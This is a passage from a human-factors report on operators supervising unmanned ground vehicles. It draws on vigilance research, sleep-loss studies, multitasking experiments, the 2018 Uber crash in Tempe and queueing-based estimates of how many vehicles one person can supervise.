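Lower sensitivity and greater caution are hard to tell apart in practice because watchers raise so few false alarms. An operator with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent would average three in 200 harmless pictures, but could raise one or six by chance. With 75 percent hits, one false alarm gives a *d′*, the measure of sensitivity, of 3.25, and six give 2.56. Teichner rejected the theory for vigilance data altogether because of this and other problems. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek (2016) made a related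 criticism of newer experiments, arguing that when false alarms are already near zero, a more cautious watcher can look like a less sensitive one.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal to help distinguish caution from lapses of attention. People who have become cautious should still report very obvious signals, whereas people whose attention has lapsed will miss some of those too. They found evidence that people became more cautious, less sensitive to the signal and more prone to lapses over time. Lapses matter most when supervising a vehicle, because a larger or brighter warning does not help an operator who is not attending to the screen.

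### Why watching wears people down

The best-known explanation for why alertness declines is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which operators cannot replenish during a continuous watch. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews gave this explanation in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008).

There is good evidence that watching is hard work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports NASA-TLX workload scores at the upper end of the scale, generally above those for mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning, with mental demand and frustration contributing most. The scores rise when signals are harder to see. In one experiment, people's ratings of their own fatigue rose by 120 percent during a 40-minute watch, and in others their stress hormone levels rose. Harder conditions also impair performance more when the watcher must hold a standard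 in memory, as resource theory predicts. The theory's weakness is that nobody has measured the resource itself, so researchers infer its depletion from the same poor performance they want to explain.

The rival explanation is underload, in which a watcher with almost nothing to do stops working at the task and thinks about something else. Helton (2015) describes the long dispute over whether performance declines because the task is demanding or because its monotony leads people to disengage. Results from Jack Adams and colleagues in the early 1960s fit the underload explanation. Their watchers monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. But when Harry Jerison gave people three clocks to monitor, their performance dropped from the first signal. Adding demand seems to help only up to a point, and later experiments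 found that point to be rather low.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing with the same mental capacity. An operator who has watched an empty track for 40 minutes has gained little from it, and could instead be planning the next route or checking whether a friend has answered a message. On this view, the longer nothing happens, the harder it feels to keep ignoring those alternatives.

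The effect of Mackworth's telephone message fits this account well. The message gave the watchers a new reason to pay attention, and they improved at once, although without rest their resources should not have recovered. A defender of resource theory can reply that people usually keep some capacity in reserve and can use it briefly when pressed. The full recovery after a half-hour break does not settle the matter, since every theory predicts it.

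In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that two brief switches to another task during a long watch prevented the usual decline in performance, which suggested that the watchers had grown used to their goal rather than become exhausted. William Helton and Paul Russell reported a contrary result a year later in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*. A crew should not rely on a few seconds' distraction when a proper rest is available.

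The resource and underload accounts may also describe people in different situations. A participant who has to respond every few seconds must keep watching, which takes effort. An operator can avoid that effort by looking away, because the vehicle will probably manage.

### Lost sleep and the hour of the day

Tiredness from a long watch is easy to confuse with tiredness from too little sleep or from working at the wrong hour, but the remedies differ. Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour away from the clock test. A break does not replace a night's sleep, however, and neither a break nor coffee resets the body clock of an operator working at four in the morning.

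Sleep loss can reduce detection much more than an hour at the screen does. In a simulated radar task described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detections fell from 100 percent to 70 percent as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours. That is three times the drop between Mackworth's first and second half-hours, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. After a single night without sleep, sensitivity declines and the vigilance decrement can become steeper.

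In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of experiments on short-term sleep deprivation. They expressed each effect in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Sleep deprivation had its largest effect, almost 0.8, on lapses in simple attention. Its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. A tired operator may therefore reason well about a route but fail to notice that the vehicle has left it.

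A sleepy person works almost normally, then stops responding for a few seconds. During a three-second lapse, a supply robot at 8 km/h travels nearly seven metres, and a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 25 metres.

Soldiers more often sleep badly for weeks than stay awake for three days. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited people to six or fewer hours in bed a night for two weeks and found that their performance declined as much as it does after one or two nights without sleep. The participants hardly noticed how much it had declined, so asking operators whether they feel fit to continue is a weak safeguard. Sensors that detect fatigue could supplement their answers.

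Alertness can return faster than it is lost. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a study in which people who had been awake for 40 hours returned to their normal level after four hours of sleep, and those who had been awake for 64 hours did so after eight. But it reports that people detect signals less well after a normal eight hours of sleep if they sleep several hours earlier or later than usual. An operator who moves from day to night duty is at a disadvantage on the first night, even when properly rested.

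The impairment from lost sleep is worst in the early morning. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker (2003) pooled records from industrial shift work and estimated that the risk of injury or accident was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Factory work is unlike UGV supervision, and the figure does not isolate the effect of the hour, because people on night shifts are often short of sleep too. It is still relevant to Ukrainian crews, who do much of their driving at night because darkness gives the vehicles some protection.

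### Watching a car drive itself

Drivers of partly automated cars are in much the same position as UGV operators, except that they are on board. At level 2 of the standards body SAE International's driving automation scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the driver may attend to something else until the car signals them to take over.

In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2023), Figalová, Bieg and colleagues put 23 people in a prototype automated Volkswagen Golf on a test track in Stuttgart. None had used an automated vehicle before. The car drove two-kilometre loops at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. Each person did three 17-minute rides, in varying order: one driving manually, one constantly supervising the car (level 2), and one at level 3, after being told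 that the car would alert them in advance if they had to take over. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity by electroencephalography (EEG) and asked participants about their workload and sleepiness.

Workload on the 100-point NASA-TLX was 14 points lower at level 3 than in manual driving (0.69 standard deviations) and 11 points lower than at level 2 (0.54 standard deviations). Level 2, which requires constant supervision, was therefore about as much work as manual driving. Sleepiness on the Karolinska scale was 0.8 points higher at level 3 than in manual driving (0.41 standard deviations).

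The EEG results were consistent with this. Alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) over the front of the head tend to increase with fatigue, and theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) with mental workload. Drivers had more alpha activity (effect size 0.41) and less theta activity (effect size 0.25) at level 3 than when driving manually. According to the paper's summary, drivers were also sleepier at level 3 than at level 2, but the detailed results establish a difference only between level 3 and manual driving.

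The effects were modest, the group was small, and the rides were shorter than Mackworth's first half-hour. The experiment also had no hazards to detect and no takeovers, so it cannot show that the drivers would have performed worse. But it suggests that people respond quickly to what they believe their job is, because the loops were the same at levels 2 and 3 and much of what changed was the instruction. Telling UGV operators that the vehicle will alert them when it needs help removes most of the work of supervision, along with the chance that they will spot a problem the vehicle has missed.

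In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton (2018) measured how well people detected hazards while monitoring a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Participants had to report hazardous vehicles. As the drive went on, they caught fewer hazards and reacted more slowly, and they rated the task as demanding. The experiment required them to keep watching, which tired them.

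### Are real operations less dull?

Some psychologists doubt that any of these findings apply to skilled work. Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that laboratory tasks were too unlike operational ones to justify the countermeasures that researchers were proposing. The typical participant is a student with a few minutes' practice who looks for a meaningless flicker and loses nothing by missing it. Peter Hancock went further in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), suggesting that the decrement results largely from the tasks that experimenters and designers impose, since people rarely choose to stare at one thing for hours.

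UGV operators do have more to keep them awake, because the scene changes, they know the ground, and soldiers they may have met are waiting for the load. Practice also helps. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found in 1981 that after several hundred trials, people who had learned to detect a signal automatically showed no decline during the watch. But this works best when the signal always looks the same. An operator might learn to react automatically to a red tilt warning, but this would be harder with a mine under wet leaves, which looks different every time.

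The wartime radar operators became less vigilant over time despite their motivation and training, and soldiers show the same effect in more realistic settings. In an experiment by Richard Johnson and Donna McMenemy (1989), described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, soldiers stood in a mock foxhole for three hours, watched a realistic scene and fired a simulated rifle at silhouettes that popped up. They became slower to detect the targets, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

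If Hancock is right that designers create the decrement by giving people long, passive watching jobs, designers of self-driving UGVs can create it too. The Lava regiment's supply run would have left its operator with little to do for most of the way, and boredom makes long, quiet missions harder. The laboratory evidence is strong enough to plan for a decline within the first hour, but the laboratory tasks differ too much from watching off-road video to predict how many mines or drones an operator would miss.

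### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Rest has the best support as a way to keep operators alert. Besides Mackworth's experiment, Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) studied accidents between scheduled breaks at an engineering plant and found that the risk in the last half-hour before a break was about double that in the first half-hour after one.

A simple rotation would copy Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off. Over a 12-hour duty, each operator spends six hours at the controls, so two seats staffed day and night need the eight people calculated earlier. With an eight-hour duty, each operator spends only four hours at the controls, and the same two seats need 12 people. A crew that already has two qualified operators for one seat can rotate without extra staff if the second has no other essential job.

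The time off has to be a real rest. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports another experiment in which people worked 12-hour days of one-hour watches mixed with data entry, and those with more data to enter felt more strained. People who switched from monitoring two things to monitoring one also did worse at first than people who had monitored one throughout. An operator who spends every break watching the feed from an escort drone is therefore unlikely to come back fresh. Changeovers are also risky, because the new operator knows less about where the vehicle is and what it has just passed. Crews should change over at a planned halt or on an easy stretch, even if that makes a turn ten minutes longer.

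Having two people watch the same screen does not reliably improve detection. If each missed a quarter of the signals and their misses were independent, together they would miss only about 6 percent. Some experiments with pairs and teams have found an improvement, but others have found none, and in at least one the team did worse than people working alone. In one study, a companion helped only when the companion could see how well the watcher was doing, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from knowing that somebody is checking.

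Feedback on hits and misses also improves detection. It is easy to give in training but harder on a mission, because nobody knows about a mine that both the vehicle and the operator have missed. Airport security services solve a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling screeners immediately whether they caught them. A UGV's software could likewise insert an old picture of a mine among its detections. It would have to cancel the alarm as soon as the operator responded, so that the vehicle didn't stop under fire for a mine that wasn't there.

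Inserted signals also help by making signals less rare. With a *d′* of 2.93, the operator described earlier, who minimises total errors, would catch 46 percent of mines if one picture in a hundred showed one, but 76 percent if one in ten did. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with many signals later detect more of them, whether signals in the later test are common or rare.

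An event is anything the operator has to check, whether it is a real signal or a harmless picture. When events come faster, operators detect signals more slowly and less accurately, even if experimenters keep the share of real signals constant. A vehicle that sends its operator every dark patch on the track therefore makes a missed mine more likely, though it may keep the operator busy. Inserted pictures should replace some of the harmless ones so that the operator doesn't have to check pictures at a faster rate. The software can also reduce that rate by discarding patches that are very unlikely to be mines, but if it discards a real mine, the operator has no chance to catch it.

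Display design can also make monitoring easier. People detect a signal more reliably the longer it stays visible, up to about four seconds, and when a sound accompanies it. If a reference image appears beside each new one, the operator does not have to compare the new image with a remembered one. Heat and noise can also be a problem in a crowded armoured control vehicle. Detection gets worse in prolonged heat above 32 °C, and continuous noise above 90 decibels impairs people monitoring several sources.

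A sudden change of pace remains a problem for all these measures. In a 1975 experiment by Judith Krulewitz and colleagues, people who switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate from the start. A UGV operator faces the same switch when a vehicle leaves a quiet track and starts flagging objects near the front, so it is better for a fresh operator to take over in the last few minutes before that point than in the first few minutes after it.

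## What happens when the operator has other work, or too little?

Rest and rotation help an operator whose only job is to watch a vehicle, but many operators must also answer the radio, update a map or aim a weapon. On a quiet run, an operator may have too little to do and pick up a phone after twenty idle minutes. In both cases the vehicle gets only part of the operator's attention, but the remedies differ.

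### Why two screens are worse than a screen and a voice

Most people can drive along an empty road while listening to the news, but not while reading it. In the early 1980s Christopher Wickens explained such differences with **multiple resource theory**. It holds that people have several partly separate supplies of mental capacity, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same ones. Seeing and hearing use different supplies, as do spatial and verbal tasks. Perceiving and thinking also use partly different supplies from responding, whether by hand or by voice.

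Applied to an operator who is teleoperating a UGV, the theory ranks some common extra tasks as follows:

| Task | Sense | Content | Response | Shared with driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperating the UGV | Sight | Space | Hands | – |
| Aiming a gun on another screen | Sight | Space | Hands | All three |
| Reading and typing messages | Sight | Words | Hands | Two |
| Answering the radio | Hearing | Words | Voice | None |

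In the version that Wickens published in 2002, interference rises with the total demand of the two tasks as well as their overlap, so a glance at a battery gauge causes little interference even though it uses the eyes. Sharp vision also covers only about two degrees, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, so nobody can read two screens at once.

Talking can also interfere with driving. In a simulated driving task, David Strayer and William Johnston found in 2001 that people missed about twice as many traffic signals while talking on a phone, and a hands-free phone was no better than a handheld one. Some radio calls require the same kind of thought as driving. For example, an operator who has to say how far the vehicle is from a bridge must picture the terrain to answer. In 1984 David Navon objected that the idea of mental resources is flexible enough to explain almost any result. The theory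 is still useful for choosing between two designs, but a commander cannot use it to predict how many mines a distracted driver will miss.

### What a switch costs

An operator with two screens has to alternate between them. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), reports that basic laboratory experiments consistently find slower responses and more errors just after a switch. A cue or a moment to prepare can reduce these effects. In those simple tasks, responses are typically slower by a fraction of a second. Squire and colleagues had people direct a team of simulated robots in a game, and found that switching tasks slowed their responses by several seconds, as did changing from attack to defence.

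An operator who changes tasks every ten seconds and needs two seconds to refocus after each switch spends a fifth of the time doing neither job properly.

The operator also misses events. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), participants monitored video from a drone and a UGV, looked for targets, planned routes and answered spoken questions. They also had to report when the icon of a target they had already found moved on the map. Half of these moves happened while the UGV stopped and its status bar flashed, and the others while participants were attending to the drone. Participants detected few of the moves, and fewest when the status bar flashed at the same time. Psychologists call this change blindness. A sudden movement normally draws the eye, but a simultaneous flash elsewhere can hide it, and afterwards the new scene looks ordinary.

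An operator who returns from another task may act on an outdated understanding of the situation. Mary Cummings found in 2004 that instant messages drew people away from supervising simulated cruise missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they came back. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues review, pilots noticed only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. On a supply run, an operator who reads a message while the vehicle passes a junction may not realise afterwards that it is on the wrong farm track, because the track looks just like the one before.

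### One soldier as gunner and robot operator

Armies would like to reduce the crew by one person by having a vehicle's gunner operate a robot too. Multiple resource theory predicts that the two jobs will interfere with each other, since both involve searching an image and moving a control by hand.

In a 2009 simulator study, Jessie Chen and Carla Joyner had participants detect and fire on targets as a gunner would while monitoring a UGV, managing a semi-autonomous one or teleoperating one. Participants also had to communicate periodically with a simulated crew. Their performance fell when they had several complex tasks at once. When the UGV could do some of its own driving, they could concentrate on the harder work and step in only when needed. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it supports a warning against combining the two jobs more than it supports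 any particular crew size.

*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports a separate experiment at the University of Central Florida, in which participants drove model robots through a miniature Iraqi city while watching for important objects. When they did everything manually, they spotted an object and stopped the robot with 37 percent accuracy. When software did the spotting and stopping, accuracy was 67 percent in one condition and 58 percent in another. The software had the same task in both conditions, so the nine-point difference between them may mean little, but accuracy was at least 21 points higher with the software than without it.

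Designers can also give the gunner an aid that flags possible targets. Like a human watcher, the aid makes more false alarms or more misses depending on its cut-off, and the two errors disrupt the operator in different ways:

- **False alarms** teach the operator to respond slowly or not at all when the aid sounds. Researchers say that the operator's compliance falls.
- **Misses** teach the operator not to trust the aid's silence. The operator's reliance falls, and they keep checking the aid's picture at the expense of the other job.

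In several experiments, false alarms did more harm overall than missed targets, because people who had heard too many false alarms also stopped trusting the aid when it was silent. But when Chen and Peter Terrence tested an aid that gave false alarms and one that missed targets in a 2009 simulation of combined military and robotics tasks, the result depended on how well participants thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves good at it did worse with the aid that gave false alarms because they tended to ignore it, while those who rated themselves poor at it did worse with the aid that missed targets because they relied on it too much.

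The effort of checking an alert matters too. Chen's team later built RoboLeader, a software agent that watched over several robots and proposed new routes to the operator. Participants scanned for targets better when RoboLeader was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the display, which let participants dismiss a false alarm with a quick look at the map. Participants whose agent missed things had to keep returning to the map, so they spent less time looking at the targets but knew more about the map.

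False alarms can take more or less of the operator's time than misses, depending on how quickly the operator can check each alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aid raises 30 false alarms an hour. Checking them takes 90 seconds at three seconds each, or 450 seconds at 15 seconds each. If the aid instead stays quiet but misses things, an operator who looks over every 20 seconds for a second and a half spends 270 seconds an hour on checking. In this example, false alarms take less time as long as the operator can dismiss each one in under nine seconds. Neither setting makes a poor aid useful. Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier studies and found that an aid with less than about 70 percent reliability was worse than none.

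Splitting the work between two people avoids the conflict, but automation may then relieve only one of them. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) tested 240 civilians in teams of six, with a driver and a lookout in each of three simulated convoy vehicles. The lookouts searched for targets while doing a shape-monitoring task. Each team made four 16-minute drives: without help, with self-driving vehicles, with software that alerted the lead lookout to targets, and with both.

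Automation reduced the workload that drivers reported. The lookouts' workload was higher to begin with and did not change. The driving software did none of their work, and the target alerts left them with two tasks to watch. The drivers in the automated vehicles could perhaps have done some of the searching, though the experimenters had also told them to be ready to take back control. A unit that buys self-driving vehicles to reduce strain should check which crew member is under strain.

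### Operators on foot

A soldier who controls a small robot while walking has to watch the screen, the ground and the surroundings. In multiple resource theory, the sharp vision used for reading is partly separate from the wider vision that keeps a person upright and on course. This would explain why people can walk down a corridor while looking at a phone. But the soldier also needs sharp vision to place their feet on rubble, and to check the surroundings where someone may be aiming at them.

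Infantry soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, tried speech control to free their hands and eyes. It saved time and effort when they had to work the robot's arm while driving, because they could give the arm commands by voice and steer by hand. It was also quicker than manual control for choosing items from a menu. Speech suited single commands such as "take picture", but it worked badly for continuous movements such as turning the robot or aiming its arm, because spoken commands come in separate steps.

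At the same base, researchers tried to make soldiers feel they were where the robot was, using stereo vision and a remote camera that followed the operator's head movements. This made no significant difference on an easy search task, though soldiers preferred it. On a harder task, with added sound that showed each target's direction, soldiers identified targets better, responded faster and reported less workload than with a helmet display and joystick. However, the equipment was bulky, and soldiers immersed in the robot's surroundings have difficulty noticing what is happening around them.

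Barnes and colleagues report how well soldiers controlled the robots, but not how much they failed to notice around them. Civilian evidence suggests that people can miss a lot even when their eyes are free. In 2010 Ira Hyman and colleagues asked people who had just crossed a university square whether they had seen a clown on a unicycle. About half of those who had walked alone without a device had noticed him, compared with a quarter of those talking on a phone. The clown was harmless and nobody had been told to look out for him, so a soldier on patrol would probably do better. Still, speech control that frees the eyes does not guarantee that the soldier will see what is in front of them. The Ukrainian team described earlier had a separate navigator and guard, which took more people but meant the driver did not have to look in two directions.

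### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Operators with too little work find other things to do. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hart (2010) tested how they cope over a four-hour session. Software controlled three simulated aircraft, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat. Participants created search tasks, identified targets, answered messages and approved weapon launches. They also reviewed new schedules every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and had magazines, snacks, their phones and a spare screen with internet access. Hart had complete data for 30 people.

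The mission's compulsory tasks took up an average of only 1.9 percent of the session, or about four and a half minutes, not counting time spent monitoring. Participants spent 11.4 percent, or 27 minutes, working with the system, mostly on extra work they gave themselves, such as additional searches and schedule changes. People who received a prompt every 10 minutes were no busier than those who received one every 30 minutes.

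Hart used video recordings to classify how participants spent their time. They gave the mission their full attention for 34 percent of the time and divided their attention for another 22 percent, for example by eating while they watched. For the remaining 44 percent, or an hour and three-quarters, they did not attend to it. The share of full attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off, a slower version of the vigilance decrement.

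People who paid more attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just missed statistical significance. The eight best performers were distracted for 41 percent of the session on average, barely less than the whole group. The winner was distracted for only 12 percent of it. The runner-up, whose score was almost as good, was distracted for 37 percent of the session and spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant. During the argument, he turned back to his mission about once every 86 seconds. At the same moments, the woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her laptop, and she did not make the top group.

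In the journal paper on the experiment, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) conclude that switching attention efficiently can keep boredom from doing much harm. They count four of the five best performers as distracted for more than a third of the time, whereas Hart's table shows three. Because the strategy is drawn from so few people, it is promising but not established.

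The operator's occasional absence also mattered little in this mission because most events could wait until the operator returned. Vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and a new target became available only once an hour. When a vehicle found a target, a window opened on the screen, and messages arrived with a sound. The software tracked known targets by itself and did so slightly better when people left it alone. In Hart's statistical model, each additional percentage point of time spent working with the system was associated with 0.64 points less tracking, but also with better results in finding and destroying targets.

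If an operator glances at the screen every *T* seconds, and a hazard on the road is visible for *w* seconds before it is too late to respond, the chance of seeing it is about *w/T*, as long as *w* is shorter than *T*. An operator who glances every 86 seconds is certain to see a request that stays open for ten minutes, but has only a 6 percent chance of seeing a hazard that is visible for five seconds. A supply robot moving at 8 km/h would travel about 190 metres between glances.

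### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to monitor the car and the road and take over in an emergency. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

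The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed test route, travelling at 72 km/h. The last few seconds went as follows:

- **About 6 seconds before impact:** the operator looked down towards her phone.
- **5.6 seconds:** the car's sensors detected the pedestrian. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
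- **1.2 seconds:** the software determined that a collision was imminent, but by then it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and it relied on the operator to act.
- **About 1 second:** the operator looked up.
- **0.02 seconds:** she began to steer. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit the pedestrian.

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs to start reacting about three seconds before impact to stop a car at that speed. The sensors detected the pedestrian well before then. A person may not see as far as a sensor at night, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

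The vigilance decrement poorly explains the Tempe crash. The trip was shorter than Mackworth's first half-hour, and the operator had been looking down at her phone for long periods throughout. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue. She had stopped monitoring, which the investigators describe as a typical effect of trusting automation too much. The amount of distraction mattered less than how quickly the situation could become irreversible. A woman died after the Tempe operator looked down for about five seconds, yet Hart's runner-up came second out of 30 despite looking away for over a minute at a time.

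Uber's decisions had left the operator as almost the only protection against a software error. Its engineers had set the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, without replacing everything those systems did. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, while other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two. A new tablet display had made monitoring simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a safeguard.

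Uber could have discovered the phone use earlier. A camera recorded the operator, and managers could review the footage to see whether staff were following procedures, but they rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against overtrust, along with the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

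### What displays and rules can change

A rule about looking away should be based on the longest safe glance, which is the time between when a hazard becomes recognisable and when the vehicle would reach it, minus the time needed to react and stop. In Tempe this was about 2.7 seconds, if an attentive person could have seen the pedestrian as soon as the sensors did. A UGV is slower, but its operator cannot see as far. At 8 km/h, with a ditch recognisable at ten metres, a one-second reaction, a half-second link delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 2.6 seconds. In its 2013 guidelines for in-car screens, the US road safety agency likewise aimed to keep each glance under two seconds. An operator can read one word of a message in that time, but not a paragraph. If the vehicle can reliably detect the ditch and stop by itself, the operator can safely look away for as long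 as it is acceptable for the vehicle to stand still.

Better displays help most with interruptions and with the return from them:

- **Timing.** Interruptions do most harm while a person is forming a plan or judging its result, so software can hold routine messages until the operator has finished.
- **Size.** In one experiment, shrinking the window of an interrupting task by about 75 percent, so that it covered less of the main task, helped people to resume more quickly.
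- **A list of changes.** People monitoring about 50 aircraft recovered better from interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds when a table listed what had changed and linked each entry to the map. A video replay was worse than no aid in that experiment, though a later one found that replay at ten times normal speed, or with bookmarks, did help.

Moving an alert from sight to sound or touch does not help as reliably as multiple resource theory might suggest. Marines supervising a simulated swarm responded faster when the display combined sight with sound or touch. But in a drone-control experiment, visual, sound and touch cues that pointed towards a threat worked equally well. The operator still has to look at the threat, whichever sense the cue uses.

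Rules limit phone use and conversation better than displays do, provided somebody enforces them. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began to monitor attentiveness in real time, and made Volvo's collision warning and braking available again. A ban on every diversion for a whole shift would be hard to follow. Hart's participants knew a camera was recording them, and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card, yet they ignored the mission for nearly half the session. US airline regulations are narrower, and since 1981 have barred crews from non-essential activities during taxiing, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet. A UGV unit could ban such activities at road crossings, on mined stretches and in the last kilometre before the front, and let the operator talk or eat where the vehicle can stop safely by itself.

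An operator cannot aim a gun and steer a UGV by video at the same time, whatever the display or rules. To do both at once, a unit needs either a second person or a vehicle that can go without operator input for a while.

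## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

While a vehicle runs without input, its operator can do other work, which may include supervising more vehicles. **Fan-out** is the number of vehicles one operator can keep working at an acceptable level. Published figures range from half a vehicle per soldier to more than a hundred per commander, largely because the people in the trials did very different jobs.

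### Two times and a ratio

A vehicle's **neglect time** is how long it keeps performing acceptably without attention. Its **interaction time** is how long the operator must then attend to it to restore that performance. On the hypothetical supply run, a waypoint follower's neglect time ends when it reaches the fallen tree. The interaction time covers looking at the pictures, choosing a way round and making sure the vehicle gets past.

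*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, plots a robot's effectiveness against how long the operator has neglected it. Effectiveness starts high for a teleoperated robot but drops almost immediately. It declines gradually for a robot following waypoints. For a fully autonomous robot it stays level, but lower, because the robot can handle fewer kinds of task. The paper also compares neglect to a delay on the radio link, since a robot has to wait for its next command while the operator attends to another. Methods developed for long delays, such as giving the robot a goal instead of steering it, therefore also suit an operator with several robots.

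Suppose that each vehicle can run for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While the first vehicle is running, the operator has time for five two-minute turns with other vehicles. Those five and the first make six:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

Each vehicle's share of the operator's time gives the same answer. A vehicle takes 2 minutes out of every 12, or a sixth, so six vehicles take all of the operator's time.

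An operator supervising six vehicles would have no time for anything else, such as answering the radio. In a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirected simulated cruise missiles in flight, and their performance got markedly worse once they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Keeping the operator's workload below that level reduces the limit to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 vehicles, or four in practice.

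The formula also assumes that all the vehicles are alike. For mixed teams, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) checks whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Three supply vehicles with the times above take up only half of the operator's time. But if the operator also has a recovery robot that can go just one minute unattended, the team doesn't work even though the operator has time to spare, because a two-minute turn with any supply vehicle leaves the recovery robot alone for too long.

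### Vehicles that wait

In 2008 Cummings and Paul Mitchell pointed out that the basic formula leaves out the time that vehicles spend waiting for help. A vehicle may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention, or because the operator is busy with another one. It also waits while the operator works out what is going on and what to do about it. They added these waits to the interaction time:

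fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the operator takes a minute to notice a stopped vehicle, and the vehicle spends another minute in the queue, the estimate falls to 3.5. Fatigue can lower it further by making each interaction slower. Here are the results for the example vehicle, assuming that a tired operator needs three minutes instead of two:

| Assumption | Calculation | Fan-out |
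|---|---|---|
| No waiting, operator always busy | 10 ÷ 2 + 1 | 6 |
| Operator busy at most 70% of the time | 0.7 × 6 | 4.2 |
| One minute to notice, one in the queue | 10 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) + 1 | 3.5 |
| Tired operator, no waiting | 10 ÷ 3 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Tired operator, same two minutes of waiting | 10 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) + 1 | 3 |

When Cummings and Mitchell applied their version to a simulation of several unmanned aircraft, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by as much as 67 percent. Most of the drop occurred because the operator did not notice that aircraft needed attention. Even with highly automated aircraft that acted unless the operator objected, the estimate fell by 36 percent.

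The formula gives a conservative estimate because it counts the time a vehicle waits in the queue as operator time, even though the operator spends that time helping another vehicle. The 3.5 is therefore better read as the number of vehicles that one operator can serve promptly. The operator could supervise more, but each vehicle would spend more of the mission standing still, and on an exposed track that may outweigh the benefit of the extra vehicles.

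### Requests that arrive together

Estimates based on averages are reliable only if the vehicles need help at different times. In practice, two vehicles may stop within seconds of each other, so one has to wait for the operator. The operator may then have nothing to do for a quarter of an hour, but that doesn't shorten the earlier wait.

Queueing theory can estimate the delays if the same vehicles stop at random, after an average of 10 minutes of running, and need an average of 2 minutes of help. The standard model assumes that both times are exponentially distributed. With four vehicles, the operator is already busy 47 percent of the time when a vehicle stops, and the average wait is 1.3 minutes. With six, those figures rise to 72 percent and 2.8 minutes. The operator of six vehicles is still idle for about a fifth of the shift, yet on average only four of the six are moving, compared with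 five in a perfect rotation.

This still assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently, but vehicles on the same mission face the same weather, jamming and roads. If jamming stops four vehicles at once and each needs two minutes of help, the last one waits six minutes. With six vehicles, the last waits ten. A fallen tree causes a similar backlog in a convoy, because every vehicle reaches it within a few minutes.

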